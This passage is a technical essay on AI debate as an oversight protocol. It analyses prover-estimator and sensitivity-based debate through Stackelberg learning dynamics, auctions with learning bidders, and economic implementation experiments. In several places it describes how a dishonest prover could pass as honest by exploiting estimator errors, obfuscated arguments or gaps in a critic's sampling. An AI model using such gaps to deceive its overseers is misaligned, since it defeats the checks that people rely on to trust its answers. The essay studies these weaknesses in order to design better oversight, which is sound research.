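where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split and $n$ is the length of the question. In the example η is also about 0.00004, so $1/\eta^2$ is about 650 million. With six subclaims per split, of which four support the conclusion, ρ is still 4 and the whole expression is roughly $10^{16}$ times the length of the question, before constant factors. This is an upper bound from one particular construction, and a trained network might manage with far less.

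The bound depends exponentially on the number of subclaims because the estimator has to represent every combination of answers. This conflicts with the advice to gather a lot of independent evidence. A vote over 99 papers can tolerate many mistakes, but it requires the estimator to represent $2^{99}$ combinations.

The reward of 1/256 is small, but it improves on simpler recursive debate. A tree with 99 subclaims at each of three levels has nearly a million endpoints. If only one is flawed and the critic searches at random, training gets a useful signal about once in a million debates.

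### Several estimator updates per prover update

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The prover then learns from debates against an estimator that is already close to its best response, as the Stackelberg analysis assumes.

The idea has a longer history in the theory of games with continuous strategies. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, study a leader with strategy $x$ and cost $f_1(x,y)$, and a follower whose best reply to $x$ is $r(x)$. Their leader follows the gradient

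$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial y}\,r'(x),$$

in which the second term accounts for the follower's reaction. The follower uses its own ordinary gradient and learns faster, and the ratio between the two learning rates grows without limit. In a zero-sum game, play that starts close enough to a stable Stackelberg equilibrium converges to it.

In a zero-sum game, the second term disappears once the follower reaches its best reply, because small changes in $y$ then don't affect either player's payoff to first order. A prover could therefore use an ordinary policy gradient, as long as the estimator stays close to its best reply.

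Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, show that the follower need not be infinitely faster. Both players use ordinary gradients, and the follower's learning rate is τ times the leader's. A resting point is stable for every τ above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium. Any other resting point becomes unstable once τ is large enough.

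Part of their example reduces to a game with one number per player. The leader picks $x$ to minimise

$$f(x,y)=-\tfrac12x^2-xy-\tfrac14y^2,$$

and the follower picks $y$ to maximise it. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If the follower stays at 0, the leader's cost is $-\tfrac12x^2$, so the leader gains by moving away in either direction. The follower's best reply is $y=-2x$, however, which turns the cost into $+\tfrac12x^2$ and makes the same move a loss. Under gradient learning,

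$$\dot x=x+y,\qquad \dot y=-\tau\left(x+\tfrac12y\right).$$

Play returns to the equilibrium if τ is above 2 and spirals away if τ is below 2. A slow follower lets the leader gain from deviations that a fast follower would punish in time. The same could happen in debate if the prover finds new false claims faster than the estimator learns to assign them low probabilities.

The threshold depends on the game, so a developer can't use the theorem to determine how many estimator updates are enough. Fiez and Ratliff give a way to calculate the threshold, but only for a resting point whose derivatives are already known.

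### Where the two-timescale theory stops

These results assume smooth payoffs and a follower whose payoff curves downwards around its best reply, so that every small deviation hurts. The hidden-flaw game does not meet the second condition, because the critic's payoff is a straight line in its probability $q$ of checking place 1. In version one, where the prover always lies, a critic that learns τ times as fast leaves the quantity

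$$[p(1-p)]^{\tau}\,q(1-q)$$

constant under the replicator dynamics, where $p$ is the probability that the flaw is in place 1. Play still circles the equilibrium forever, whatever the value of τ.

Neural networks are unlikely to satisfy the condition exactly either. Many parameter settings produce the same behaviour, so some directions in parameter space have no curvature.

An honest prover creates another flat direction, because an estimator that adopts the prover's answers does as well against it as one that weighs the evidence. Training can therefore push the estimator toward adopting those answers without worsening its performance, much like the critic that drifts when there are no lies to find. If the prover then begins to lie, extra estimator updates help only after the lies appear, because until then the estimator trains on honest arguments.

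The equilibria in the two-timescale theorems are also local. Neither player can do better by changing its parameters slightly, but a larger change may give the estimator a much better reply. A prover could settle on an obfuscated argument against such an estimator and still satisfy the definition of a local Stackelberg equilibrium. The debate theorem does not apply to that outcome because it compares the estimator with every strategy in its class.

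Most of the experimental evidence in these two papers comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. Fiez and Ratliff trained such networks on two standard image collections and found that a faster discriminator could improve the images and make training more stable, though the benefit depended on how strongly they regularized the discriminator. Fiez and colleagues found that their leader's gradient prevented the cycling that occurred when both networks used ordinary gradients. These experiments suggest that the recipe can help with neural networks, but image quality does not measure how far a network is from its best reply.

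### Reading success from the prover's payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that developers can tell whether training succeeded from the prover's average payoff. They argue that if the prover cannot find stable arguments that it understands, its payoff will fall below a known threshold.

In the example, an honest prover that meets the conditions earns at least 1/256 against any estimator, even a badly trained one. If a prover's measured payoff is clearly lower, either the conditions do not hold or the prover has not learned the honest strategy.

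A payoff at or above the threshold is harder to interpret. Soundness limits a dishonest prover's payoff only if the estimator is close to its best reply, and training may have produced a weaker one. A dishonest prover that exploits errors of 0.4 percentage points in the final estimates would earn about 1/256 and look honest. A payoff far above 1/256 is a warning, because a good estimator would never allow it. So the payoff can confirm success only if developers have separate evidence that no better estimator exists. They could look for one by freezing the prover and training new estimators against it, although failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

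The measurement also takes a lot of data. Against an ideal estimator, a prover that is right on 95% of questions earns at most about 0.0002 less than one that is always right. Suppose the last subclaims are true 90% of the time, the estimator gives each a probability of 90%, and the prover always declares the estimate too low. The prover's final reward then has a standard deviation of 0.3, so it takes about 2.4 million debates, each ending with a human judgement, to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.0002.

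## Honesty as a dominant strategy: sensitivity-based debate and second-price auctions

In prover–estimator debate, a lie fails only if the estimator has learned a good reply to the prover it faces. In October 2026, Li and colleagues removed that requirement with a protocol in which the critic follows the same procedure against every opponent. They describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters.

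Alice says whether a claim is true, splits it into sub-claims and says which of those are true. Her sub-answers have to imply her answer to the original claim under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote. If too small a number of mistakes in her sub-answers would be enough to overturn the conclusion, Bob demonstrates this and Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way. After $d$ splits, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

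### Which sub-claim to check

In the vote example, Alice says that 60 of 90 papers support a statistical method. If most of the papers don't support it, she must be wrong about at least 15 of those 60. Bob can then pick one of the 60 at random, without knowing which ones she is wrong about, and find a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/4.

Other rules call for uneven sampling. Bob gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge 0$ and solves a linear program:

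$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in B} t_i\ge 1 \ \text{ for every set } B \text{ of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion.}$$

The smallest possible total is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which equals the stability factor ρ from prover–estimator debate. Bob picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. In the vote, each of the 60 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/15, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion also requires that a shared dataset be genuine, that sub-claim could overturn the conclusion on its own, so it needs a weight of 1, which raises ρ to 5. Bob then checks the dataset one time in five and each supporting paper one time in 75.

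If Alice's answer to the original claim is wrong, correcting her wrong sub-answers would change the conclusion, so they form a set that overturns it. This set has a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks a sub-answer from it with probability at least 1/ρ.

The designer sets a limit on ρ. With a limit of 4, Alice loses at once if only 50 of 99 papers support the method, because ρ is then 50. She also loses if she presents an obfuscated argument as 1,024 claims that all have to be true. She could stay within the limit by arranging the same claims as ten successive two-way splits, each with a ρ of 2, but Bob then reaches the false claim in as few as one run in 1,024.

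With 90 sub-claims, the linear program could have close to $2^{90}$ conditions. Symmetry makes the program easy to solve for a simple vote, but Bob would need a similar shortcut for more complicated rules.

### What it costs to catch a lie

With ρ limited to 4 and three splits, a single run catches a wrong answer with probability at least $(1/4)^3$, or 1/64. The probability that $n$ independent runs all miss it is at most $(63/64)^n$, so 293 runs catch it with at least 99% probability. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, the full tree has about 970,000 endpoints. A vote in which 66 of 99 papers agree has a ρ just under 4, so it stays within the limit.

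This guarantee covers each question separately, unlike the one for prover–estimator debate. An honest Alice wins every run if she can correctly answer every sub-claim she introduces and can find arguments within the limit.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol could do much better with the same decomposition. Suppose a checker consults human judgement $m$ times. Some set of endpoints would overturn the conclusion if people judged them differently, yet the checker looks at that set with probability at most $m/\rho^d$. Reversing those judgements would change the correct answer, and the checker would usually see no difference. A checker that errs with probability at most ε in both cases therefore needs

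$$m\ge(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d.$$

For an error rate of 1% and $\rho^d=64$, the minimum is 63, so 293 runs is less than five times the minimum. The count includes Bob's own consultations of human judgement. In doubly-efficient debate, a person would judge only one step, but Bob might have to examine all 970,000 endpoints. The bound assumes that the endpoints are different questions, that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and that nobody can see the inner workings of human judgement.

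Both results treat the human verdict as correct. If people misjudged 1% of final claims at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 293 runs about 95% of the time, so the designer would have to count her losses rather than rely on a single one. An honest Alice would lose 1% of runs and a dishonest one perhaps only 2.5%, and it would take roughly 1,500 runs to tell them apart with 99% confidence.

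### How dominance affects a learner

Li and colleagues report no training run to support their claim that dominant-strategy equilibria are more stable to train for. The learning rules themselves offer a partial test. Under multiplicative weights, the relative probability of two actions $a$ and $b$ depends only on how much each would have earned so far:

$$\log\frac{x_T(a)}{x_T(b)}=\log\frac{x_0(a)}{x_0(b)}+\eta\sum_{t<T}\,[u_t(a)-u_t(b)].$$

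If $a$ is strictly dominant, every term in the sum is at least some fixed positive amount, so $b$ dies out exponentially fast even if the opponent cycles or behaves erratically. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves that dominated actions disappear under a broad class of such rules, including actions that become dominated only after others are eliminated. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) extends the result to noisy payoffs but does not give a rate. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) studies rules outside this class and finds that strictly dominated strategies can remain very common when players copy one another in a way that favours frequent strategies.

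If $a$ is only weakly dominant, some terms are zero. Once the opponent stops playing strategies against which $a$ and $b$ earn different payoffs, the sum stops growing and $b$ survives. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) notes that ordinary replicator dynamics need not eliminate weakly dominated strategies.

Honesty is only weakly dominant for Alice. If she is honest, she wins every run whatever Bob does, so she doesn't have to keep track of his strategy. But if Bob checked only true sub-claims, she would also win every run by lying.

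Bob's position is worse. When Alice is honest and her claim is correct, he loses whatever he does, so nothing in his reward keeps his sampling accurate. He can drift like the critic in the hidden-flaw game. In the example with 90 papers, if Bob came to ignore 15 of the supporting papers, Alice could safely lie about those 15.

Bob's sampling isn't even weakly dominant in a single run under the usual definition. If Alice always lies about the same 15 papers, he would catch her every time by sampling only from those, but only a quarter of the time by sampling from all 60. Li and colleagues prove that sampling works against every Alice, not that it is the best reply to every Alice. The difference matters little over 293 runs, where sampling already wins at least 99% of the time against a wrong answer. But a developer who rewarded Bob after each run would encourage him to learn Alice's habits.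 Alice would then have a reason to change them, and the circling seen in the hidden-flaw game could return.

The developer can avoid this by not training Bob. When the rule for combining sub-answers is explicit, ordinary software can solve the linear program and draw the random number. Alice is then the only learner, and a wrong answer lowers her chance of winning a run by at least 1/64. If honesty is feasible on 99% of questions and Alice's average reward is within α of the best possible, she is wrong on at most a fraction $0.01+64\alpha$ of them. For 95% accuracy, α can be about 0.0006, which is about 16 times the tolerance in the prover–estimator example. Rewarding Alice only if she wins all 293 runs would raise the tolerance to about 0.04 but require up to 293 human judgements per reward.

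The best argument for Li and colleagues' claim about stability is therefore that Bob doesn't have to learn. If he does, auctions are a useful comparison, because researchers have studied real learning algorithms in auctions where honesty is weakly dominant.

### Bidders who stop learning

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay, so bidding one's true value is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

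How often a bidder sees evidence of this depends on rivals' bids. In an example from *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026), a bidder values an object at \$3.50, bids are in whole dollars, and a tie means no sale. The dominant bid is \$4. It earns 50 cents more than a bid of \$3 when the highest rival bid is exactly \$3, and the same amount otherwise.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied software agents that bid for human users in a long series of second-price auctions. In their main example, two multiplicative-weights agents had values of 1 and 0.5. They never bid above their values, and after each auction they learned what every possible bid would have earned. The agent with the higher value soon won every auction, but it paid an average of about 0.27 instead of 0.5. The other agent kept bidding anywhere from 0 to 0.5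 and never settled on its true value.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this outcome is typical. The low-value agent bids exactly 0.5 often enough at the start that its rival learns to bid higher. The expected number of rounds in which the rival bids too low is finite. In every other round, any bid the low-value agent could make loses and earns zero, so the sum of payoff differences stops growing and the agent's bid probabilities stop changing before it has learned to bid only its true value.

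Regret doesn't reveal the problem, because a bidder who can't win at a profit loses nothing by bidding too little. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) points out that truthful bidding is only one of many Nash equilibria of this auction, and that any mixture of the low-revenue equilibria is consistent with regret minimisation.

Users can also gain by lying to their own agents. A user with a value of 0.4 who reports it truthfully would lose to a rival with a value of 0.5. If the user claims a value of 1, the agent wins at an average price of about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction.

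First-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids, have no dominant strategy. Yet in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, the same kind of agents did reach the outcome the second-price auction was designed to produce, with the winner paying close to 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for a large class of algorithms, assuming that play converges. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that no earlier theorem had shown that simple no-regret learning leads to this outcome.

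A losing bidder is in much the same position as Bob facing an honest Alice, since neither can change their own reward. The consequences are more serious in debate because Bob's careless checking gives Alice an opportunity to lie, while low losing bids cost the seller money but give the winner no reason to behave differently.

### Why some bidders did learn the truth

Experiments with another algorithm, Q-learning, seem to favour dominance. A Q-learning bidder keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each bid, usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two such bidders, who each valued the item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, bids converged to 0.95 in second-price auctions, and first-price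 auctions earned an average of only 0.24.

But the second-price equilibrium in this experiment is strict. When both bid 0.95, each wins half the auctions and earns 0.05 per win, and a bidder who bids less always loses. Kolumbus and Nisan's low-value agent had no such incentive to keep its bid high.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested whether dominance explained the difference between first-price and second-price auctions. They used auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids, where truthful bidding stops being dominant if the winner's own bid has any weight. When that weight was small, the bidders still always reached the competitive outcome, so the researchers concluded that dominance was not the main reason for the difference. They argue that a first-price winner gains by lowering its bid to just above its rival's, which repeatedly draws both bidders back to low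 bids, while a second-price winner gains nothing by doing this. However, when the researchers made the algorithms explore low bids more often, bids ended below the equilibrium in both formats.

The contrast between the two formats also depends on the bidders' algorithms and their settings. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low-bid outcomes depend on the parameters of the Q-values. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023, last revised March 2026) varied ten features of the auction and the algorithm over 1,024 simulations. For an item worth 1 to every bidder, average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions, a difference well within chance. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21%. Second-price auctions earned more when bidders used contextual bandits, which take information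 about each auction into account, while first-price auctions earned more when bidders used algorithms that spread a fixed budget over many auctions.

Learners can fail to settle on even a strictly dominant strategy if they update their estimates unevenly. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analyse Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal is strictly dominant. While both players cooperate, each learns that cooperation yields a high payoff. One then discovers that betrayal yields even more, the other soon starts betraying too, and both players' estimates for betrayal fall. Because they now rarely cooperate, their estimates for cooperation stay high, and they eventually return to it.

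The cycle disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates of all actions at the same speed, for instance because it learns what the other actions would have earned. Banchio and Skrzypacz saw a similar effect in first-price auctions. When bidders learned the lowest winning bid and used it to update every estimate, their bids rose close to the competitive level. Debaters normally get only bandit feedback, which shows them the payoff of the action they took but not of the others.

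### Making honesty strictly better

Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, extended Kolumbus and Nisan's result to all deterministic truthful auctions and looked for remedies. One is to change how fast the bidders learn relative to each other. The runner-up keeps bidding below its value on average if the eventual winner learns at least as fast, but it becomes truthful in many auctions, including the second-price auction, if it learns strictly faster than the winner. This resembles the advice to update an estimator more often than a prover.

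The more dependable remedy is to add a little randomness, so that every bid sometimes affects the outcome and bidding truthfully is strictly best. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that the bids of a broad class of no-regret learners then converge to their true values. For example, the seller could occasionally pick a bidder at random, draw a price between 0 and 1, and sell at that price if the bid is at least as high. A bidder with a value of 0.5 who bids 0.3 would then sometimes miss a profitable purchase. According to earlier work they describe, bidders also learn to be truthful if their values change every round, because the same bidder doesn't always lose.

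The incentive can be very small. If each bidder gets such an offer in 1% of rounds, bidding 0.3 instead of 0.5 costs an average of 0.0002 per round. More randomness would speed up learning, but the seller would lose more revenue by selling to the wrong bidder. Aggarwal and colleagues show that a seller who uses one auction for all $T$ rounds can lose revenue of order $T^{3/4}$ compared with truthful second-price bidding. The seller can reduce this loss to about $\sqrt T$ by starting with a heavily randomised auction and switching to an ordinary second-price auction at a round set in advance. Over a million rounds, the two losses are roughly 32,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

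A developer could train Bob on a similar schedule, planting many lies in Alice's arguments at first and fewer later. After the switch, the bidders keep what they learned because they see exactly what every bid would have earned. A neural network gets noisier feedback, so Bob might drift once lies became rare. Freezing his weights at that point would prevent the drift, but Alice could then learn to exploit any gaps in his sampling.

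## Economic mechanisms played by people who learn

Few mechanisms can make honesty a dominant strategy the way a second-price auction does, so economists have also designed mechanisms in which the desired outcome is only an equilibrium. They have tested some of these on people who played repeatedly for money.

A mechanism of this kind also has to rule out unwanted equilibria. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, consider people who all know some fact that a court cannot verify. A contract could ask everyone to report the fact and impose a bad outcome on all of them if the reports differ. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, but so is everyone telling the same lie. One remedy is a mechanism with a single equilibrium, though this does not guarantee that people will find it.

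### Splitting a game into pieces

Abreu and Matsushima invented a mechanism that can remove unwanted equilibria with a very small fine. Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested it on a game in which two players each choose red or blue. Each earns 480 points if both choose red, 240 if both choose blue, and nothing if they differ. Without the mechanism people nearly always choose red, but in this test the designer wanted them to choose blue.

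The mechanism splits the game into $T$ pieces. Each player submits a list of $T$ choices in advance, and each piece pays $1/T$ of the original amounts. The player whose list has the earliest red choice pays a fine, and both pay it if their first red choices are for the same piece.

With eight pieces, a red match earns 60 points and a blue match earns 30. Suppose the fine is 90. A player who planned to start with red does better by changing that first choice to blue. The change gives up 60 points but avoids the fine if the opponent starts with red, and it gains 30 points if the opponent starts with blue. Starting with red is therefore strictly dominated. Players who realise that nobody will start with red can apply the same reasoning to the second piece, then the third, until only the all-blue list is left after eight steps.

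With $T$ pieces, the fine only has to exceed $480/T$ points, so 5 points would be enough for 100 pieces. At equilibrium nobody pays it. Glazer and Rosenthal doubted that people would follow such a long chain of reasoning, but Abreu and Matsushima disagreed.

### What the players did

Sefton and Yavaş recruited 90 people and assigned 30 to each of three versions, with four, eight and twelve pieces. The fine was 90 points in all three. After a practice game, everyone played 14 games for money, each against a new opponent.

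With eight or twelve pieces, all-blue is the only equilibrium. With four pieces, a red match pays 120, more than the fine, so the best reply is to copy the opponent's list exactly, and there are many equilibria.

The results were almost the reverse of what the theory suggests. In the four-piece version, 29 of the 30 players submitted all-blue lists in the last game. In the longer versions, only about one list in thirty was all blue over the last seven games. Players usually began with three or four blues and then chose red for the rest, however long the list was. They seem to have reasoned through about four steps, which is enough to reach the end of a four-piece game. Players who reached an all-blue list had a strong reason to keep it, because changing the last choice to red against an all-blue opponent loses 150 points.

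Sefton and Yavaş also ran the experiment with 90 more people on a game in which both players would be better off at the designer's equilibrium but reaching it was risky. With four pieces, 43% of the lists were all blue, and with twelve, 38% were. With eight pieces, 11 of the 30 players submitted an all-blue list in the first game and none did in the last.

Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, used the red-and-blue type of game again, with ten pieces and different payoffs. They ran five sessions with 16 or 18 players each. Everyone played three practice games and 14 for money. This time play did move towards the equilibrium. None of the 43 games in the first paid round ended with both lists entirely as the designer wanted, but 30% did in the last round. Sessions with identical rules differed greatly. Over the last seven rounds,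 59% of games in one session ended this way, while none did in two others.

The researchers compared this with a sequential version by Glazer and Perry, in which players take turns and see each other's choices, and whoever is last to choose the unwanted colour pays a fine. Players can solve it by reasoning backwards from the final move, which Glazer and Perry considered simpler. The predicted outcome occurred in 10% of its paid games, compared with 15% when players submitted lists simultaneously, but the difference was not statistically significant.

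### Why learning was slow

Learning should eventually lead to the equilibrium in these games, because the players who switch to red earliest always gain by waiting one more piece. Once they wait, the next group becomes the earliest and also gains by waiting, and this repeats until nobody chooses red.

But the other players may have little reason to change their play. In Sefton and Yavaş's eight-piece game, a player who chooses one more blue gains 30 points against an opponent who switches at the same piece or later, and loses 60 against one who has already switched. Waiting therefore raises a player's average score only if fewer than a third of opponents switch earlier. Suppose a third of players switch after three blues, a third after four and a third after five. A player in the middle group gains nothing on average by adding a blue, and a player who chooses five blues would lose points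 on average by adding a sixth.

The same calculation for the other versions gives the following gains, converted to cents:

| Version | Opponent switches earlier | At the same piece | Later | Average for the middle group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sefton and Yavaş, 8 pieces | −15 | +7.5 | +7.5 | 0 |
| Sefton and Yavaş, 12 pieces | −10 | +12.5 | +5 | +2.5 |
| Katok and colleagues, 10 pieces | −20 | +30 | +10 | +6.7 |

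The order matches how the switching points moved. They hardly changed during the session in the eight-piece version, rose somewhat and then levelled off in the twelve-piece version, and rose most clearly in Katok and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is only suggestive, because that experiment also used computers instead of paper forms and gave players more practice.

The theorem that regularized learners eventually abandon dominated actions does not establish how long this takes. A designer who adds pieces to use a smaller fine also adds steps that learners have to complete.

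### Announce, challenge, choose

Moore and Repullo show that a mechanism with at most three stages can implement almost any rule as the only subgame-perfect outcome, if people value something divisible, such as money.

Suppose a seller's good is worth either 20 or 60 to a buyer. The buyer and seller both know which, but a court does not. The two want the price to be 10 if the good is worth 20, and 30 if it is worth 60. A mechanism of Moore and Repullo's type could work as follows.

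1. The buyer announces the value.
2. The seller either accepts the announcement, in which case they trade at the corresponding price, or challenges it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 20 and receives a new offer. The offered price is 25 if the buyer announced 20, and 65 if the buyer announced 60. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no trade and the seller also pays a fine of 20.

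When the good is really worth 60, the payoffs are:

| What happens | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer tells the truth and the seller accepts | 30 | 30 |
| The buyer lies and the seller accepts | 50 | 10 |
| The buyer lies, the seller challenges, the buyer takes the offer | 15 | 45 |
| The buyer lies, the seller challenges, the buyer refuses | −20 | −20 |

A buyer who lies and is challenged does better by taking the offer, so the seller gains by challenging a lie. The buyer therefore does better by telling the truth. If the good is worth only 20, the buyer would refuse to pay 25, so the seller has no reason to challenge a true announcement.

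There is also a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer lies and threatens to refuse any offer. The seller accepts the lie because they would lose 20 points by challenging it. Subgame perfection eliminates this equilibrium, since the buyer would lose 35 points by carrying out the threat.

Learners have to discover all this from experience. The seller gains by challenging a lie only if the buyer takes the offer more than 46% of the time. If buyers always take it, a buyer still gains by lying unless sellers challenge more than 57% of lies. Once most buyers are honest, neither side gets much practice at making or responding to challenges, so their plans can drift, as the responders' plans do in the ultimatum game when low offers become rare.

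### Fines that provoke retaliation

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, reports a laboratory test of a Moore–Repullo mechanism. The mechanism failed to produce truthful announcements in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, traced much of the problem to the fines. Buyers retaliated against sellers who had challenged them legitimately. Sellers in turn were reluctant to challenge false announcements, which Fehr and colleagues consider the mechanism's main weakness.

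In the example, a buyer who lies and then refuses the offer gives up 35 points and reduces the seller's payoff by 65. A buyer would do this out of spite only if hurting the seller by one point were worth at least 0.54 points to the buyer. Raising both fines to 60 makes retaliation more attractive, even though larger fines look like a stronger deterrent. The buyer still gives up 35 points by refusing, but the seller now loses 145, so the threshold falls to 0.24 points.

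Suppose each person would give up at most half a point to take one point from the other. With fines of 20, the buyer would take the offer, so the seller challenges lies and the buyer tells the truth. With fines of 60, the buyer would refuse the offer. The seller could still challenge a lie to punish the buyer, but would lose 70 points to take away 110, or 0.64 points for each point taken. That is more than the seller is willing to give up, so the buyer can lie safely.

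In the paper's *Online Appendix*, Fehr and colleagues prove that every mechanism of this kind has such a weakness if its price depends on the value. For each one, some distribution of vengefulness, the same for buyers and sellers, leads some buyers to lie. The researchers then designed a mechanism that makes sellers feel aggrieved exactly when they should challenge. In their experiments, this mechanism was more robust and achieved high rates of truth-telling.

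This failure may not carry over to oversight protocols, because an AI system trained only on its own payoff would have no reason to retaliate.

### Paying for a public good

A public good such as street lighting benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so they have a reason to understate how much they want. The Groves–Ledyard mechanism, named after the economists Theodore Groves and John Ledyard, addresses this with a penalty for disagreeing with other people. Each of $n$ people proposes an amount $m_i$, which may be negative, and the community provides the total $X$ at a cost of $c$ per unit. Person $i$ pays

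$$\frac{cX}{n}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\left[\frac{n-1}{n}\,(m_i-\mu_{-i})^2-\sigma^2_{-i}\right],$$

where $\mu_{-i}$ and $\sigma^2_{-i}$ are the mean and sample variance of everyone else's proposals. The payment consists of an equal share of the cost and a penalty for being far from the others' mean, minus a refund that the person cannot influence. The penalties and refunds cancel out across the group, so the payments exactly cover the cost.

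Let $V_i(X)$ be the value of the good to person $i$ and $\mu$ the mean of all the proposals. Person $i$'s best proposal satisfies

$$V_i'(X)=\frac{c}{n}+\gamma\,(m_i-\mu).$$

When we add these equations for all $n$ people, the differences from the mean cancel and leave $\sum_i V_i'(X)=c$. At equilibrium, the group as a whole values one more unit at exactly its cost, which is the condition for an efficient amount. This is true for every positive value of the punishment parameter γ, so an analysis of the equilibrium alone would give a designer no reason to prefer one value to another.

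The choice matters a great deal to people who are learning. Take five people whose values are $V_i(X)=a_iX-\tfrac12X^2$, so that each additional unit is worth less than the one before. If the other four raise their combined proposal by one unit, person $i$'s best proposal changes by

$$\frac{\gamma-5}{5+4\gamma}.$$

Suppose all five start one unit below their equilibrium proposals, and in each round everyone switches to a best reply to the previous round's proposals. The table shows how far each proposal is from equilibrium.

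| γ | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 too high | 3.16 too low | 315 too low |
| 2 | 0.92 too high | 0.85 too low | 0.45 too low |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.71 too low | 0.50 too low | 0.03 too low |
| 100 | 0.94 too low | 0.88 too low | 0.53 too low |

When γ is small, people see that the total is too low and all raise their proposals at once, overshooting. A larger γ discourages each person from moving far from the others' last proposals. If γ is very large, they follow one another so closely that the whole group moves slowly.

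### When best replies rise together

A game is supermodular if raising my action never becomes less worthwhile when other players raise theirs. My best action then rises with theirs or stays the same. The five-person example is supermodular when γ is at least 5. In general, γ must be at least $n$ times the rate at which any person's marginal value falls.

This helps learners because it keeps play between two paths that each lead to an equilibrium. Suppose that proposals must lie between a lowest and a highest value, and that everyone starts at the lowest. Their best replies can only be the same or higher, and since higher proposals never lower anyone's best reply, play climbs until it reaches an equilibrium. If everyone starts at the highest value, play falls to an equilibrium in the same way. Play from any other starting point stays between these two paths because best replies preserve the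 order. If the game has only one equilibrium, both paths lead to it, so play from every starting point does too.

The argument still holds if people respond to an average of recent rounds instead of only the latest one, or if they respond at different speeds, because their play still ends up between the two paths. A designer can therefore predict convergence without knowing exactly how people learn. If there are several equilibria, however, the argument shows only that play ends up in the region between the lowest and the highest.

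Supermodularity is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the five-person example, simultaneous best replies converge whenever γ is above 1.875. Supermodularity also doesn't ensure that people will converge quickly. Sefton and Yavaş's eight-piece game is supermodular if players use only lists that switch from blue to red at most once, and almost all of them did. The game also has a single equilibrium, but the players were still far from it after 14 games.

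To guarantee supermodularity, a designer needs to know how quickly people's marginal values fall. Choosing a very high γ to be safe slows learning and makes mistakes expensive. Someone who proposes one unit more than the others' average pays a penalty of 2 when γ is 5 and 40 when γ is 100. The refunds return this money to the group, but not necessarily to the person who paid it.

### Potential games

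In a potential game, there is a single function $P$ such that whenever any one player changes strategy, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in $P$. Players who improve their own payoffs one at a time therefore raise $P$ with each move. If the game has finitely many strategies, they must eventually stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium.

The five-person example is also a potential game, with

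$$P=\sum_i a_im_i-\frac{X^2}{2}-\frac{cX}{5}-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i(m_i-\mu)^2.$$

If everyone continuously adjusts their proposal in the direction that raises their own payoff, they climb this function together. The error in the total shrinks at rate 5, and the differences between people shrink at rate γ. Play converges for any positive γ, even at γ = 1, where simultaneous best replies diverge. With discrete steps, play converges only if the learning rate is below both $2/5$ and $2/\gamma$, so people again have to learn slowly when γ is large.

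A designer can also use prices to choose which function the players climb. Suppose 100 drivers must cross a river. The tunnel always takes 100 minutes, while the bridge takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Without a toll, drivers keep moving to the bridge until it is about as slow as the tunnel, and together they spend around 10,000 minutes travelling. The designer could charge each bridge user a toll equal to the delay they cause the others, which is worth $x-1$ minutes when $x$ drivers use the bridge. Crossing the bridge then costs each driver $2x-1$ in time and toll. A driver who switches to the bridge, bringing the number there to $x$, changes both total travel time and their own cost by $2x-1-100$. Every switch that lowers a driver's own cost therefore lowers total travel time, and the drivers stop switching when 50 of them use the bridge and the total is 7,500 minutes.

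The designer doesn't need to calculate the best number of bridge users in advance. The toll depends only on how many drivers are currently using the bridge, and as drivers adjust to it, they reach the best number.

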